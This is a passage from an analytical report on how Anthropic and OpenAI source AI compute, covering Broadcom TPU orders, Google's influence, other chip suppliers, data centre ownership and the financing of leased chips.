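It is less clear whether Broadcom delivers chips or finished racks. Tan described the orders he disclosed in 2025 as orders for racks. But when Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked about racks in June 2026, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips." The contracts Rijo read, however, set prices per pod, a large group of chips wired together to work as one machine. Most likely, another company assembles the racks around Broadcom's chips and Anthropic receives complete systems. The difference matters more for interpreting Broadcom's sales figures than for Anthropic, which needs complete systems either way.

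Broadcom presumably could not supply a Google design to another company without Google's consent. Google seems to have given it by contract, since Anthropic (2026) announced the April expansion as an agreement with both Google and Broadcom. Google probably earns something from each chip, because it paid for much of the design, but the amount is not public. The published contracts black out the prices, and Google's own filings don't disclose the amount either. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen business ties, only four of which both sides name. Those four do not include Google's shareholding or its cloud contract.

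Anthropic also depends on Google's software. Programs for TPUs are compiled with XLA, which translates a model's operations into instructions for the chip, and Google maintains the TPU version. In August 2025, a bug in that version sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next token. Anthropic worked around the bug in its own code but needed Google's compiler team for a proper fix. OpenAI can hit similar bugs on Jalapeño, but it doesn't have to ask a competitor to fix them.

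### From $21 billion of racks to 16 gigawatts

Broadcom and Anthropic have described the TPU purchases in different units and with varying degrees of commitment.

| Date | What they announced | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $10 billion of racks for an unnamed customer | Order |
| October 2025 | Up to a million TPUs, over 1 gigawatt in 2026 | Agreement with Google Cloud |
| December 2025 | A further $11 billion of racks for late 2026; Tan names Anthropic as the customer for both orders | Order |
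| March 2026 | About 3 gigawatts in 2027 | Tan's forecast |
| April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 | Agreement, with a condition |
| June 2026 | 5 gigawatts from 2027 | Tan's account of the April agreement |
| September 2026 | 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026, then 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027 | Under way; "expected" |
| September 2026 | Another 10 gigawatts in 2028 | "Line of sight" |

Two companies seem to be supplying the same gigawatt in 2026. Tom's Hardware places it under the October agreement with Google Cloud, while Tan counts a gigawatt as Broadcom's. The two rack orders, which total $21 billion, suggest that Broadcom is supplying about that much. On the June call, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen recalled that Tan had previously put Broadcom's share of a gigawatt at $15 billion to $20 billion, and at that price the orders would buy roughly 1 to 1.4 gigawatts. Broadcom's finance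 chief, Amie Thuener, also said on the September call that the $35 billion of lease finance closed in June was for a 1-gigawatt Anthropic deployment already under way. Anthropic would not need that finance for chips in Google's cloud. Most likely the October announcement covered both rented and leased TPUs, and the two gigawatts overlap. Without a breakdown from one of the companies, it is safer to count one gigawatt than two.

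For 2027, the only figure from a regulatory filing lies between Tan's March and June numbers. Broadcom reported in April that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through it, as part of a larger commitment, and that Anthropic's use of the capacity depended on its continued commercial performance. (InterCapital, an investor site, spreads the 3.5 gigawatts over 2027 to 2031. By Tom's Hardware's account, 2031 is the end date of a separate agreement, on parts for Google's own racks, which Broadcom disclosed in the same filing.)

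The difference between 3.5 and 5 gigawatts may be capacity that reaches Anthropic through Google Cloud. Broadcom makes TPUs for Google too, so Tan could reasonably include that capacity. His comments to Rasgon in June support this explanation. He said that Broadcom still planned to ship a total of 10 gigawatts to its customers in 2027 and that "nothing has changed" since March. An unchanged total would be odd if Anthropic had just ordered 2 gigawatts more, but it makes sense if Tan had previously counted those gigawatts under Google.

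The size of Broadcom's financing programme, however, suggests that Google isn't paying for part of Anthropic's share. Broadcom set up the programme to fund more than 20 gigawatts for the two labs by the end of 2028, and Tan's September figures for the labs total just over 22. Anthropic may therefore have ordered more from Broadcom after April. Either way, only 3.5 gigawatts appears in a Broadcom filing, and the only source for the rest is Tan's statements.

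He also made a bolder forecast in September. In June, he had said Anthropic's access to the 5 gigawatts would begin in 2027, but now he expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 gigawatts that year.

The 10 gigawatts for 2028 exceed all the earlier capacity in the schedule combined, and they have the least support. When Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether the number included Google's chips, Tan said it was for Anthropic alone but did not mention a contract. Signed agreements therefore appear to cover between 4.5 and 6 of the 16 gigawatts in the schedule.

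Broadcom would have to make far more TPUs to meet even the 2027 figure. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that it shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs to all buyers in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. The October 2025 agreement implied about a million chips per gigawatt. If an 8i draws 50 percent more power than an Ironwood, 5 gigawatts would take about 3.3 million chips, or about 830,000 a quarter. Anthropic alone would then take about as many TPUs as Broadcom now ships to all buyers. This looks achievable at the recent growth rate, though Google will want more chips as well.

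### Google's hold on Anthropic

Google chooses how each generation of TPU balances training and inference, and Anthropic has to plan around that choice. Tan says that Ironwood and the 8i are both optimised for inference. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Inference chips suit Anthropic better than that share suggests, because research also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model has to write out many attempts at a problem for a grader to score.

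New chips also go to Google first. In the quarter that ended in August, Broadcom shipped Ironwood to both Google and Anthropic but shipped its successor, the 8i, only to Google, and it planned the same for the following quarter. This may just reflect what each company ordered, but it means Google is installing a chip that Tan puts on a par with Nvidia's Vera Rubin while Anthropic is still receiving the older one.

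Anthropic's cloud contract with Google is hard to leave. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic can end it if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it. A fall in demand for Claude would not be grounds for ending it. Anthropic's own customers, however, can leave at any time, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In a slump, Anthropic would therefore lose revenue while still owing Google the contract minimum.

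Google is also a large investor in Anthropic. Rijo reports that it can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are not disclosed in the published contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google may also buy up to $10 billion of stock at the public offering price, although any purchase would reduce the amount available under a separate financing facility. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Google's shares as Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them, so Google would have to influence Anthropic through money and chips. A company set up by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board.

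So far there is little sign that Google has used its position to hold Anthropic back. Tan expects Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027, at a time when Google says it cannot get enough computing. Google would hardly have signed the April agreement if it wanted to deny a competitor chips. It also has good commercial reasons to supply Anthropic, because it collects cloud payments, gains if Anthropic's shares rise, and can spread the cost of designing each TPU over more chips. Refusing might not have slowed Anthropic much, since other suppliers were eager to sell to it.

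Google's leverage would matter more in the next negotiation, because signed contracts protect Anthropic only for the chips they cover, and most of the 16 gigawatts may not be under contract yet. If Google asked for a higher price in 2028, or kept a new generation of chips to itself for a year, Anthropic would have to accept that or move work to other hardware.

### Trainium, GPUs and the rest

Anthropic has prepared for that by buying many kinds of accelerator. When it announced the April deal, it said it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs so that it can "match workloads to the chips best suited for them" (CRN, *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*). It has since added AMD and Fractile, a British startup, as suppliers.

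| Chip | Supplier | Contracted amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 and Trainium3 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | At least $110.0 billion to Amazon, used or not |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX | Access to its Colossus sites | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029; either side can leave with 90 days' notice |
| Mainly Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft | Azure cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion, used or not |
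| AMD MI450 GPUs | AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt due in the first half of 2027 |
| Fractile chips | Fractile | First order | About $250 million |

These are mostly ceilings or minimum payments. They don't show how many chips of each kind run Claude today, and Anthropic has not published a breakdown. The SpaceX contract gives some idea, because at the full rate it costs $7.5 billion every six months, which is 84 percent of what Anthropic spent on all its computing in the first half of 2026. So Anthropic is currently spending heavily on Nvidia's chips, whatever Tan expects for 2027. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also started using AMD's older MI355X.

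The balance between chip designs shifts if the contracts are filled to their limits. The TPUs in Tan's schedule, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs add up to 23 gigawatts, and TPUs make up about 70 percent of that. Without the uncontracted 10 gigawatts for 2028, the TPU share drops to a little under half. Both percentages exclude the SpaceX and Microsoft GPUs, which have no comparable figure in gigawatts. Anthropic could therefore end up relying mainly on Google's design or using it as one of several, depending on orders it may not yet have placed.

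Other suppliers also have several roles. Amazon designs Trainium, rents it to Anthropic and owns part of Anthropic, though its contract caps the stake at 12 percent. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic when it won Anthropic's order. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists commitments of up to $10 billion from Nvidia and up to $5 billion from Microsoft, alongside an Azure contract then worth $30 billion. Each of these companies would like Anthropic to use more of its hardware, which gives Anthropic some bargaining power with all of them.

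That power has limits, because moving a model to a different chip takes work. Each family of accelerators needs its own kernels, and engineers have to check that the model's answers are as good on the new hardware. AI coding tools have made this work much quicker, as OpenAI found with Jalapeño, but a company that decides to replace a gigawatt of TPUs may still have to wait a year or more for the new chips.

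### A chip of its own

Anthropic has started to build a team that could design its own accelerator. *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic hired Amir Salek to set up and lead the team as it prepared for its stock-market listing. Salek founded Google's custom chip business in 2013 and led work on the first seven generations of TPU, so Anthropic is now receiving chips that its new head of chip design helped create. The article also says that Anthropic plans to work with Samsung to design hardware and models together.

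This is good evidence that Anthropic wants its own chip, but the chip is years away. OpenAI will have needed more than three years to get from its first hires to chips in volume. At the same pace, Anthropic's chip would arrive in volume around the end of 2029, too late to contribute to any of the 16 gigawatts. Broadcom might not be involved, since Samsung can manufacture both processors and memory. Anthropic's pursuit of its own chip could eventually lose Broadcom its largest customer, although Tan presents the labs' wish for their own silicon as good for the company.

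Anthropic currently fails the first half of the own-silicon test because it has no chip designed around its own models. Google and Broadcom designed the TPU for Google's workloads, so Anthropic is buying another company's XPU. For Anthropic, that is closer to buying a GPU than to having a chip designed for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

Anthropic may not lose much by this in practice, because the 8i specialises in inference, as Jalapeño does. Anthropic avoids the cost of a failed tape-out and gets a chip line that has been in production for ten years. But it gives up the chance to plan its models and hardware together. It also gives up some of the savings, because Google presumably takes a share, which OpenAI doesn't have to pay anyone for Jalapeño.

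Anthropic does better on the other half of the test, which is whether it chooses the chips for each site. In a rented cloud, it chooses from what the owner has installed, which increasingly means Trainium at Amazon and TPUs at Google. With the TPUs it leases through Broadcom, however, Anthropic appears to have chosen the chip first and then found sites that would take it, so no cloud provider could insist on another. If the 5 gigawatts for 2027 arrive on those terms, Anthropic will have more control over what goes into its data centres than you would expect of a company without its own chip, though it will still need Google's agreement for the next generation.

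## Who builds and runs the data centres

Two of the three largest known AI data centres carry a lab's name. Epoch AI, which tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, lists them as Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, in Indiana, and OpenAI Stargate Abilene, in Texas. But Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. The other three in the top five belong to SpaceXAI (the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX), Meta and Microsoft. If Tan is right, OpenAI and Anthropic will end up with their own sites, as Meta has.

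### The layers of a site

A data centre starts with land, often a lot of it. The campus that the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, covers 1,200 acres. For electricity, a utility can connect the site to the grid through a substation, or the developer can build a power plant next door, usually one that burns natural gas. Builders put up the shell and install cooling equipment and backup generators. The chips go in next, along with the switches and cables that join them into one system. Once the data centre is running, technicians maintain the power and cooling and deal with any failed parts, while software engineers decide which jobs run on which machines.

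A different company can handle each layer, but a cloud provider such as Amazon handles all of them and rents out the machines. A colocation provider supplies the building, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own chips. Some developers lease a whole campus to one tenant for up to 20 years.

The table shows who handles each layer at the labs' main sites. It leaves out networking because the switches normally come with the racks and belong to whoever owns the chips. A dash means the arrangement is unclear.

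| Site | Land and building | Power | Chip owner | Daily operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe and partners | Grid and on-site gas | Oracle | Probably Crusoe (building) and Oracle (machines) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | On-site gas | Oracle | – |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Grid | Oracle | – |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | On-site gas | Oracle | – |
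| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Grid | Oracle | – |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Mostly SB Energy's own generation | SoftBank | SB Energy |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Probably grid | SoftBank | – |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | – | Amazon | Amazon |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | – | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| Anthropic Direct sites | Partners | Partners, with some on-site gas | Leasing companies | Partners, for Anthropic |
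| Theseus sites (planned) | Macquarie funds and GIC | – | – | Theseus |

### OpenAI's sites

Stargate is a $500 billion building programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers its seven American sites, all of which will run OpenAI's workloads. Going by the companies' 2025 announcements, Oracle will own the hardware at five sites and SoftBank at two. Usually, a developer constructs the building, Oracle installs the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them.

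Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists these sites as "direct builds", which overstates OpenAI's role. For Abilene, it names OpenAI alongside Oracle, Lancium, Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. OpenAI uses the whole campus, but as a customer. Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk said on the company's September earnings call that six of the eight buildings "have now been delivered to the customer". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by the start of November.

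In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). This is apparently the same deal that Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described in June as sealing a pivot "from building to renting compute". OpenAI was never going to own the machines at the Stargate sites either, so the pivot was smaller, and less at odds with Tan's prediction, than it sounds.

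It is unclear what OpenAI's rent covers. If SB Energy supplies only land, power and buildings, OpenAI can fill 10 gigawatts of data centres with chips of its own choosing, which would be a large step towards becoming the hyperscaler Tan describes. If the rent also pays for chips that SoftBank buys, as it will at Milam County, the deal is closer to a very large cloud contract.

A campus in Georgia might be the first that OpenAI pays for itself. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center* (Collins, 2026) puts the budget at just over $9 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion for 0.82 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Chips must account for most of that, so OpenAI's $30 billion looks like enough for the land, power and buildings in Georgia but not for the hardware. Labs also describe long-term rent as spending or investment,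 so the $30 billion doesn't prove that OpenAI will own the buildings.

OpenAI has people who could run a site. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI executive* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Uday Ruddarraju took charge of its compute and data centre units in October. He used to run infrastructure at xAI, which owned its chips, so he has done the job Tan expects OpenAI to take on. His predecessor, Sachin Katti, stays as an adviser.

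### Anthropic's sites

Anthropic is a cloud customer at its largest known site. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes a campus where Anthropic uses Trainium2 chips that Amazon designed and owns. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that New Carlisle is only part of the capacity Amazon has promised under a ten-year agreement from April.

Anthropic also uses every chip at one of SpaceX's data centres in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. But it is far from controlling the site, because either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. In August, Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a London startup, about $45 billion over six years for cloud capacity in West Virginia,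 according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. It says they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and could learn about its business from the computing it orders. To reduce this dependence, Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in buildings that partners run on its behalf, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. It expects the programme to supply a growing share of its computing.

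*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026. Anthropic names Fluidstack as a company that develops and operates data centres for it. Its stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments".

Anthropic owns very little of this. When Anthropic (2025) announced its sites with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, it called them a $50 billion investment in facilities "custom built" for its workloads. But in the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on all property and equipment. Amazon's guidance for the year implies that it spends more than that per day. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. These leases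 cover chips as well as buildings, so the total can't be converted into gigawatts. Landlords, developers and leasing companies are putting up the money, which they can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

Anthropic's newest programme follows the same pattern. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will "develop, operate and lease" data centres to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the company. According to Dina (2026), someone other than Anthropic pays for the data centres. The partners will look for sites together, starting in the United States.

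It is less clear how much of the running of its data centres Anthropic means to do itself. In June, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd carried a wire report, based on a story in The Information, that Anthropic planned to "lease and manage" its own data centres and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over 1 gigawatt. The October prospectus describes a smaller role, in which partners secure the property and power and manage the sites day to day. Anthropic may have changed its plans, or the June report may have used "manage" loosely. The prospectus is better evidence, because a company can be sued over what it tells investors in a prospectus.

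Anthropic is hiring people with data centre experience. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure empire* reports that Anthropic hired Tim Hughes from STACK Infrastructure, the company developing OpenAI's New Mexico site, and Brett Rogers, who spent six years building data centres at Google. The Decoder also reports internal talk of securing at least 10 gigawatts over several years.

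Anthropic's power commitments bring it closest to an owner's position, because they give it many of the risks of owning a site, although as a tenant it does not get the property at the end. Some contracts run for 20 years with annual price increases, and they are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Where a site burns gas, Anthropic pays for the fuel, with no upper limit. It has guaranteed up to $500 million of one colocation provider's power purchases. Anthropic also promises in *Covering electricity price increases* to cover any rise in local consumers' bills that its data centres cause.

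### Running, under construction and announced

The figures below come from the most recent public count for each site. The last column gives the date of that count, not of the site's completion.

| Lab and site | Running (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Announced or contracted (GW) | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Abilene | 0.82 | – | – | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, five other Stargate sites | – | 8.1 | – | April 2026 |
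| OpenAI, Lordstown | – | – | up to 0.3 | April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Georgia | – | – | 3.2 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, SB Energy campus | – | – | 10 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, New Carlisle | 1.04 | 0.89 | – | October 2026 |
| Anthropic, Colossus 1 | 0.34 | – | – | June 2026 |
| Anthropic, first Direct facility | size not public | – | – | October 2026 |
| Anthropic, preliminary leases | – | – | over 1 | June 2026 |
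| Anthropic, TeraWulf site in Kentucky | – | – | 0.40 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, Nscale site in West Virginia | – | – | 0.46 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, Theseus | – | – | no total given | August 2026 |

The rows don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 1 count only the power that reaches the computers, while its figures for the unfinished Stargate sites include cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent. With overheads included, Abilene is a 1.2-gigawatt site. Some of Anthropic's entries may also overlap, because the Kentucky lease could have begun as one of the preliminary agreements. Cape Fear Advisors reports that lease in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing a filing by the data centre company TeraWulf.

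The labs use much more than the 2.2 gigawatts shown as running. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*, which relays a document OpenAI gave to investors, puts OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic at 1.4 for 2025. Blockport is not a strong source, but Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, gives the same figure for Anthropic and expects 5 gigawatts for 2026. Much of the difference is probably ordinary cloud capacity in many buildings that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also use for other customers, and satellite images can't show which customers are using which machines.

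### How much of the move has happened

Tan said the labs' move to running their own data centres is "actually happening", but neither lab is known to own a running site. Other companies own all 2.2 gigawatts at the named running sites, including the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only users at some of these sites, which gives them more say than an ordinary cloud customer has, but they are still buying a service. Anthropic is also buying a service at Nscale, as both labs are when they use Azure.

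Anthropic leases its Direct facilities as dedicated sites, and the Kentucky and Theseus sites should work similarly. Leasing doesn't count against it here, since the established hyperscalers also lease many of their buildings. Anthropic chooses the equipment at these sites, which is an important part of operating them, and decides what the machines do. Forlini describes an "orchestration layer", software that took Anthropic years to build and that assigns each job to a suitable chip at one of its hosts. Anthropic's partners do the physical work of running the buildings. Whether Anthropic makes the final decision when something breaks would depend on contracts that are not public.

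Tan is right that the change has begun for Anthropic, though only one facility is known to be open, and its size is unknown. Most of the leases that had not started by June begin between 2026 and 2028, so the change should be much easier to see by the end of 2027.

The case for OpenAI is weaker. It has no running site of this kind, and its projects that are furthest along follow the Stargate model, in which Oracle owns the machines. The Georgia and SB Energy campuses might give it more control, but so far there is little evidence for this beyond their size. OpenAI has the stronger case on chips, because it has its own design and Anthropic doesn't.

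### Why sites set the pace

Tan told analysts that whenever he gives a forecast, he considers whether customers will have buildings ready for the chips. According to CRN, he wondered whether chips that Broadcom ships will be "deployed on a timely basis", and said that unfinished building shells and memory shortages can both delay customers.

Abilene and New Carlisle show how long the work takes when it goes well. Crews began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024, and the first building was fully running 16 months later. All eight buildings took about 29 months. Amazon also needed 16 months to get the first seven buildings at New Carlisle running. Epoch AI expects the next 14 to take 22 months from the first foundations, until March 2028.

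These times exclude finding land, getting permits and often securing power. Abilene had a head start because a 200-megawatt substation had stood there since 2022. Elsewhere, developers may wait years for a grid connection, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites will avoid the queue by burning gas on site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* counts 6.8 gigawatts of generation that Stargate's developers are building for themselves, more than the peak demand of any American city except New York. The developers meant this to save time but, as Cleanview's title suggests, it hasn't given OpenAI an advantage over its rivals so far. Crusoe did, however, put up the first two buildings at Abilene faster than any others Cleanview has measured.

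Tan said that work on sites for 2028 has to start now, which fits the construction times. Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends around the start of November 2028. To be ready by then, a site that takes 29 months to build would have had to break ground in June 2026, while one that takes 16 months could wait until July 2027. Anthropic says it arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so most decisions about chips for 2028 will fall in the same period.

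Tan expects Anthropic to add 10 gigawatts in 2028 and OpenAI more than 5. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, so the two labs would have to fill about as much new capacity in one year as all of those sites have now. The largest of them, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.25 gigawatts. Tan allows for delays. In Statementdog's transcript, he bases the 2028 revenue forecast on which sites will be ready that year.

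Anthropic seems to be planning for less capacity than Tan describes. Parekh, drawing on The Information, puts its total capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and "over 15" in 2028. That is an increase of 4.5 gigawatts in 2027 from all suppliers, whereas Tan expects 5 gigawatts from TPUs alone. The increase in 2028 would be about 6 gigawatts, whereas Tan expects 10.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also estimates that it will take $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but it does not list this in its table of firm commitments. Lenders put up about $35 billion for its first leased gigawatt, and at that rate the money would cover around 4 gigawatts. Anthropic may well order more, and "over 15" could mean much more than 15. But on current evidence, Anthropic has not secured enough sites for Tan's 2028 figure, and it has less than a year to start the rest.

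Several projects slipped or shrank in 2026:

- OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then signed up with Crusoe for a 900-megawatt site next door.
- In April, Epoch AI thought that four buildings at Abilene were running and that the campus would be finished in the third quarter. Oracle's statements later suggested that only two had been running, and the last buildings took until about November.
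- Lordstown, the Ohio town where SoftBank and Foxconn have a site, banned future data centres. Residents also opposed the Michigan site, and Collins reports that OpenAI offered commitments to people in Georgia to avoid the same trouble there.

None of these ended a site that was already under way, and the Abilene decision may have done OpenAI little harm, since it later signed for much larger campuses. But delays are expensive. Parekh estimates that Anthropic would gain $1.3 billion from opening capacity a month early, and the company is pressing its partners to build faster. Anthropic pays the big clouds only as they deliver, as Sean points out, but it still loses the revenue it would have earned.

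### Who picks the chips

Arya worried that whoever provides the building or the money might also choose the chips. At the sites running today, the hosts mostly do choose them. Amazon filled New Carlisle with Trainium2, and Epoch AI expects Trainium3 in the next buildings. Oracle installed Nvidia chips at Abilene. At Colossus 1, Anthropic took over a site that already had Nvidia GPUs. The labs agreed to these arrangements, and they may not mind much whose chips they get when computing is scarce. But these sites will not bring Broadcom any accelerator orders.

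Some hosts also accept a lab's choice of chip. Companies other than Google house the Google TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom. Microsoft's expected purchase of 40 percent of the Jalapeños would be a better example, because Microsoft has its own accelerator and would still be buying OpenAI's. No host is known to have refused a chip that either lab asked for, but this is weak evidence, since a refusal would probably happen in private, before anyone signed a contract.

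Anthropic's long leases should protect it here. Its chip leases from Broadcom run for five years and some of its site and power contracts for 20, so it could fill the same building with four generations of hardware, choosing the chips each time. Tan didn't mention that Anthropic could also use that freedom to drop Broadcom. But a hall designed for one kind of cooling may not suit every chip. New Carlisle, for example, cools its machines with outside air, whereas at least six of the Stargate sites circulate liquid in a closed loop.

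Guarantors are a subtler risk. Google has guaranteed payments for a data centre in Louisiana that Anthropic will use, and the two companies have discussed more guarantees. Google gains when Anthropic buys TPUs, so it has a reason to prefer sites that will hold them. Such a preference would be good for Broadcom, which makes TPUs, but it would also be an example of the influence Arya described.

His doubt applies most strongly to OpenAI. Most of the capacity now under construction for OpenAI is at sites where Oracle will own the hardware, and Epoch AI assumes that Oracle will buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed Oracle as the chip owner there in September. To deploy the 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor that Tan expects in 2028, OpenAI would have to persuade Oracle to buy the chips, rely heavily on Microsoft, or have other campuses ready in time. The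 obvious candidate is the 10-gigawatt SB Energy campus, but Hsiao reported in June that Nvidia was backing its lease. If the signed deal kept that support, Nvidia probably asked for something in return. Neither company has said whether the terms require Nvidia's GPUs, which is one of the most important unknowns for outsiders assessing Broadcom's 2028 forecast.

### The cloud provider as a check

Who runs a site also matters for oversight of AI. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that governments enlist the companies that rent out computing. A cloud provider can keep records of its largest customers, check some of what they report about their training runs and, if the law requires it, cut them off. This works best when one outside company runs the machines and can see how much of them a lab is using. Anthropic already spreads its work over several hosts, so each sees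 only part of it. At an Anthropic Direct site, the partner that runs the building knows how much power the machines draw and who enters, but it may have no view of the software. The company that leases out the chips may know only whether the rent is paid. If a lab ran everything itself, no outside company could check its reports, and satellite images like Epoch AI's show how large a site is but not what is being trained there. A government that wanted the same information would have to require it from the lab directly and send its own inspectors, or write reporting duties into the rules for landlords and chip suppliers. Relying on cloud providers has weaknesses too, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the labs they would be checking and all three own shares in Anthropic, which gives them reasons to be too strict or too lenient.

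## Who owns and pays for the chips

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) owns the first TPUs that Anthropic is leasing. The SPV borrowed the money to buy them and leases them to Anthropic, which is installing them at sites that Fluidstack develops. Broadcom (2026) announced the arrangement on 9 June as the first deal of the AI XPV Platform, its financing programme with Apollo and Blackstone.

### How a chip lease works

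A lease of this kind works in five steps:

1. Lenders put money into the SPV and receive a lien, a legal claim on its assets in case it fails to repay them. First-lien (senior) lenders collect before anyone else. Second-lien (junior) lenders get what remains, and charge a higher rate for the extra risk.
2. The SPV buys the hardware from Broadcom, which doesn't have to wait for the rent to come in.
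3. The lab leases the hardware, for five years in the June deal, and pays rent.
4. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the lenders.
5. If the lab stops paying, the chips have to go to another tenant or a buyer. If that doesn't raise enough to repay the senior lenders, Broadcom makes up the difference.

Broadcom's promise in the last step is a residual value guarantee. A chip's residual value is what it will be worth after some years of use, and nobody really knows what a three-year-old TPU will sell for. With the guarantee, senior lenders don't need to predict that price, because they can treat the loan as mostly a loan to Broadcom. Broadcom is large and profitable, so they charge a lower rate than they would charge a young lab. The lab gets its chips without paying for them all at once, and Broadcom makes a sale that might otherwise have been delayed.

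Broadcom seems to have negotiated both the purchase and the lease before the SPV took them over. In its filing for the quarter ended 3 May, Broadcom reported that on 8 June it had arranged for "an investor partner" to take on agreements to buy AI racks and lease them to a customer. It named neither the partner nor the customer, but the date and amounts match the deal it announced on 9 June.

### The $35 billion deal of June

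Before the deal closed, Augment reported three layers of debt. The interest rates come from a Financial Times story that Wallstreetcn relayed in October.

| Layer | Reported size | Interest rate | Who bears the loss if Anthropic defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior A1 notes | About $6 billion | 5.75% on the senior debt | Broadcom, up to a cap |
| Senior A2 notes | About $25 billion | 5.75% on the senior debt | Broadcom, up to a cap |
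| Junior B notes | $4.4–4.5 billion | About 8.5% | Whoever holds the notes |

Apollo led the deal, with Blackstone as its partner. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Apollo sponsors the SPV, buys some of its senior notes and also holds the "first loss", the part that absorbs losses before any other. It is unclear whether the first loss consists of B notes or of a thin layer of equity beneath them. It is also not public how much of each layer the two firms kept and how much they sold to other investors.

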